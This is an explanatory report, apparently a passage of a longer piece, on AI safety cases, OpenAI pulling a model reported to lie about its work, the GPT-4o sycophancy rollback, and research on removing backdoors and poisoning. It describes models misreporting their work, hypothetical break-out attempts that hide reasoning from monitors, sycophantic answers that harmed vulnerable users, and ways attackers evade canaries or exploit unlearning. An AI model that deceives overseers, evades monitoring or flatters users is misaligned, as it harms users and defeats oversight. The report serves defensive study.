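OpenAI published guidelines for "safety cases" on the day it confirmed the cancellation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as releasing it, so a company can also write a safety case for a single training run.

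A safety case has to explain why test results support a particular claim, not just list the tests that passed. For example, the argument that a training run won't harm anyone outside the company might be that the model rarely tries to break out, that the isolated environment will usually hold if it does, and that monitors will usually catch the model if the environment fails.

As an invented example, if each of these three protections fails once in 100 times and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. But a model that tries to break out may also hide its reasoning. If the monitors miss half of such cases, the combined failure rate is one in 20,000, which is 50 times higher. Testing each protection separately could give the same results in both situations. A reviewer would notice the difference only if the developer had to defend the assumption that the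 failures are independent.

A safety case should also explain what can be concluded from each result. For example, if a model makes no break-out attempts in 100 tests, the true rate could still be about 3%, even if the tests resemble real use.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier RL run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. A run's safety record would also count in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for it.

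These guidelines wouldn't have governed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only RL training, not the use of a finished model. However, OpenAI said in November that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He also wants the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes, since managers at one level may share the same incentives.

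### Was the gate effective or late?

The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. A different model reached the chatbot in September, so the company acted on test results, not on an accident involving GPT-6.1 Astra. It also accepted a commercial cost by giving up the launch a day before its annual developer conference, while its rival Anthropic had a strong new model on the market.

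But the decision was fairly easy. An agent that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI also still had a new model to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. The decision would have been harder if customers had liked GPT-6.1 Astra and the danger had fallen mainly on other people.

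The gates for training worked, but only after something had gone wrong. OpenAI strengthened its research systems after the July break-in and stopped its most capable models again after the September incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause that also came after failures. Limited internal use of a model revealed failures that the existing tests had missed, so the company paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored some access. This is a sensible way to improve tests, but it relies on the first failure doing little damage.

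### Do pledges and outside evaluators bind a developer?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared three developers' early policies, which set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

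A promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes expensive is weak protection. However, Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A written pledge therefore seems a poor guide to whether a company will slow down.

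InfoCom also reports OpenAI's complaint that it had put itself at a disadvantage by pausing without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. To address this competition, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds, with each company having to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models exceed one. The proposal does not settle how the thresholds would be enforced. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said in September that its proposed international standards were not meant as a system for licensing or approving models. In June, OpenAI had also argued that the US government's evaluators should recommend safeguards but not block releases, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

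Outside evaluators could at least check whether a company follows its own rules. On 12 September, Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi calls them credible partners but argues that the terms give them less access than Altman promised.

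Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine claims that could form part of a safety case, for example that training didn't reward models for subverting safeguards, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

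These terms let Apollo warn the public that a safety claim is weak or that it couldn't check one, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop a model. In its November account, OpenAI says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's judgements on whether safeguards are sufficient, which doesn't commit OpenAI to a review every time.

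## Rolling back GPT-4o

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, but some faulty models are released. The developer then has to roll back, which means replacing the deployed version with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. An update, rather than an attack, had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

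OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) followed on 2 May with details of the training and the tests. Willison (2025), who had criticised the first account as thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

### How the update became sycophantic

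To make an update, OpenAI trains a pretrained base model on good example answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored using several reward signals. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

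### Why the tests didn't stop it

The problem with OpenAI's tests was what they measured. OpenAI tested the combined update as well as its parts, so it avoided the mistake of relying on results for an earlier version.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the launch | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
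| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Relied on ratings, preferences and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly off | Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well in such a trial.

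OpenAI launched the update because its metrics were good, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' opinions were effectively an advisory gate, with no rule for when their doubts should stop a release.

### Five days from launch to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem without replacing the model. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

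The episode lasted about five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI spent most of that time recognising the fault and deciding what to do, so switching back to the previous version faster would have saved at most a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early test phase for volunteers. It also said it would announce small updates and list their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI didn't specify how serious a tester's doubts must be to stop a launch.

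### How automatic rollback works

A developer can prepare for a rollback before each release and have software carry it out:

1. The team stores every version with its hash, training data, code and settings, so that it can restore or rebuild it.
2. It starts the new version on separate machines while the old one keeps running.
3. The service sends a small share of requests to the new version. This is the canary release.
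4. Monitoring software tracks a measure, such as the share of requests that end in an error.
5. If the measure crosses a set limit, the software sends all requests back to the old version. Otherwise the remaining traffic moves to the new one.
6. After a rollback, the team sends the old version requests with known answers to check that it still works.

The last step is easy to forget. If the bank had switched its distance field from miles to kilometres for the new fraud model, the old model would overestimate every customer's distance from home. It would then block the wrong payments without showing any error message.

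SageMaker AI, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), automates the middle steps. In the sample settings in AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting*, the canary uses 30% of the new machines' capacity for ten minutes. If no alarm goes off, all traffic moves to the new version for a final monitoring period. SageMaker shuts down the old machines ten minutes after that period ends. With those settings, the old GPT-4o would have been shut down long before anyone recognised the fault, and OpenAI would have had to start it up again. A team that expects slow-moving problems should keep the old version ready for days or weeks.

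According to AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*, automatic rollback doesn't work without alarms, which the customer has to supply. The two sample alarms cover failed requests and response time, so neither would react to a model that gives polite, fast and harmful answers. The sample error alarm considers two ten-minute periods, but the sample canary lasts only ten minutes, so a customer who copied both could move all the traffic before the alarm had enough data. The alarm's threshold is an average error rate above 1, with no unit. If that means 1%, the alarm is strict, but if the rate is a fraction, it can never exceed 1 and the alarm can never go off. The safest way to find out is to cause errors deliberately before a real release.

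Some customers cannot use this protection. AWS's *Exclusions* lists features, such as software packages from its marketplace, that make SageMaker switch all traffic at once without a final monitoring period.

### What a canary can detect

Suppose the old version fails on 1% of requests and the team wants to notice if the new one fails on 1.5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The usual approximation for the number of requests each version needs is

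n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. This gives 7.84 × 0.02468 ÷ 0.000025, or about 7,700 requests per version. To collect that many in ten minutes, the canary alone would have to handle about 13 requests a second. If the bank scored 50,000 payments a day and sent 5% to the canary, it would need about three days.

Even then, the bank couldn't measure the most important errors right away, because it learns that it has missed a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge, perhaps weeks later. In the meantime, it can track substitutes, such as the share of payments each version blocks. Checking the result repeatedly and acting on the first bad reading would be faster, but would raise the false-alarm rate above the planned 5%.

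A canary is much worse at finding backdoors. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, the chance that a canary of 7,700 requests sees none is

0.9999⁷⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.46

When the trigger does appear in the canary, it will usually appear only once or twice. The canary would have about 77 ordinary errors anyway, and that number varies by about nine from chance alone, so one or two more would go unnoticed. The team would need about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger even once. This calculation also assumes that the trigger appears at a steady rate, which favours the defender, because an attacker who knows about the canary can wait until it ends.

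### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback changes only the answers that people get afterwards. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the April version of GPT-4o as endorsing harmful statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. Someone who actually had an eating disorder could have received a similar answer before the rollback.

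A bad version can also leave data behind. ChatGPT can remember things about a user between conversations, and OpenAI found that in some cases memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. If a faulty model influences what goes into that memory, the model that replaces it may use the same memories. The bank has a similar problem, because fraudulent payments that a faulty model misses and no customer disputes go into the next model's training data as honest. Recording which model version handled each payment would let the bank find and exclude those payments later.

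OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because it ran the model on its own servers. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't do this. Hugging Face removed the malicious models that malspark found, but it couldn't remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

The earlier version may contain the same fault. OpenAI builds its updates by further training a pretrained base model, so going back one update would remove a bad reward signal but probably not a backdoor that came from a few hundred poisoned documents in the base model's training data. A developer needs to know which data went into each version before choosing one to restore, and a chain of signed training records can provide that information.

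### Forcing a return to a flawed version

An attacker may want a rollback. If the bank has just fixed a weakness in its fraud model, restoring the old version would help someone who knew how to exploit it.

One way is to set off the alarm. The AWS sample counts client errors, which include badly formed requests, so an outsider may be able to cause them. If the limit is 1.5% and the canary normally fails on 1% of its 7,700 requests, about 40 extra bad requests would push the error rate over the limit. Comparing the canary with the old version during the same minutes makes this harder. The attacker usually can't choose which version handles a request, so bad requests raise both error rates, and the attacker would need requests that only the new version rejects.

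An attacker could also break into the deployment system and put the old file back. A signature check wouldn't stop this, because the bank's signature on the old model is still valid. The servers need a separate signed record of which versions they may run. It should contain each approved model's hash, the lowest version allowed, a number that increases with every new record, and an expiry date.

For example, the bank finds a backdoor in version 6, replaces it with version 7 and raises the minimum to 7. The servers can still return to version 7 if version 8 later fails its canary, but they will reject version 6 if an intruder tries to install it. The intruder might also supply last month's record, which still allowed version 6, but servers that store the highest record number they have received will reject it. A new server has no stored number, so it relies on the expiry date.

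This protection covers only known flaws, and someone who steals the signing key can write a new record. Requiring two people to sign any reduction in the minimum would help against both a thief and a hurried engineer. The bank also needs a plan in case versions 7 and 8 both turn out to be unsafe, such as going back to written rules or having staff review large payments.

Attackers can exploit repairs too. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect, so the model seems normal. When the developer removes the cancelling examples from the model at the attacker's request, the poison takes effect. Developers should therefore put a model changed by a deletion request through the same gates as any other new version.

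### Retraining and machine unlearning

After a rollback, the developer still needs a new version without the fault. The most thorough repair is to remove the poisoned data and retrain from scratch, but this is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning aims to adjust the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. None matched retraining across all the attacks. The table shows the results for one attack, which used 1,250 poisoned images to lower the overall accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

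| Repair | Accuracy on test images (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.62 |
| Further training on clean data | 86.69 |
| SCRUB, in which one model learns from another | 84.15 |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.80 |
| Resetting and retraining the last layers | 43.26 |
| Gradient ascent, which raises the error on the poisoned images | 10.00 |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.24 |

Three of the repairs did more damage than the poison. Further training on clean data came close to full retraining here, but typically failed against attacks meant to make the model misclassify particular images. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of those attacks on the image classifier, but didn't work as well on the language model GPT-2. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's goal can't tell which method to choose.

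Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones, so a short repair may not bring the weights back. The poison also seems to move the weights in a direction that clean examples barely affect, so more clean training doesn't reverse it. Their evidence for both explanations comes from simple linear models, and large networks may behave differently.

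The researchers also found that a common test of unlearning, a membership inference attack on the deleted examples, can be misleading. Most of the methods did well on it. They then added a secret pattern of random noise to some training images and checked whether the repaired model's gradients still matched the pattern. If the model had forgotten the images, the average match would have been zero, which none of the methods fully achieved.

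Retraining can also fail, because developers rarely find all the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that those left in the data can bring the backdoor back. They therefore designed an unlearning method that needs only some of the poisoned examples. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

### When the developer knows the trigger

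Unlearning works much better once someone has found the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trained language models to state their own triggers, then used the answers to unlearn the backdoors. The attacks' success rate fell to about 5% or less on all five models. A filter that searched prompts for the stated triggers identified poisoned inputs with 89 to 100% accuracy. Such a filter is quicker to install than a new model and could protect users during the repair.

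But a backdoor can still work when its measured success rate is low. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains why gradient ascent may only change what the trigger does. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label a business story as sport, with probabilities of 97% for sport, 2% for world news, 0.8% for business and 0.2% for science. Gradient ascent lowers the score for sport and raises each of the others in proportion to its probability. World news therefore rises fastest, and the trigger may end up turning business stories into world news, which a test that counts only "sport" answers would miss.

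Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. They report less shifting than with earlier methods, but do not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. The developer also has to know the trigger or reconstruct it. Tests after any repair should count every answer that the trigger changes.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, looked for a way to remove backdoors whose triggers nobody has found. They tested six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. They removed a backdoor by training the model on text in which the trigger appeared but normal text followed. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Training on ordinary text for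 the same number of steps left the backdoors intact, so the effect didn't come from simple forgetting.

This suggests that a developer could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. This would take little compute, since each removal run used about 84 million tokens, compared with 260 billion for the largest model in the 250-document experiment. But backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. All the triggers also had the same form, and an attacker could choose a different one. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned only to ignore groups of three strange words.

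Attackers can also target the repair process. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes how an attacker who tampers with the unlearning data can make a model appear to have forgotten something until a trigger brings it back. Forgotten material can also return without an attacker. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made image classifiers unlearn some of their training examples, which reduced accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the remaining data alone then raised it to nearly 100%. Those examples weren't poisoned, so a backdoor might not come back as easily. But a team that has repaired a model by unlearning should keep a record of the trigger and test for it again after every later round of training.
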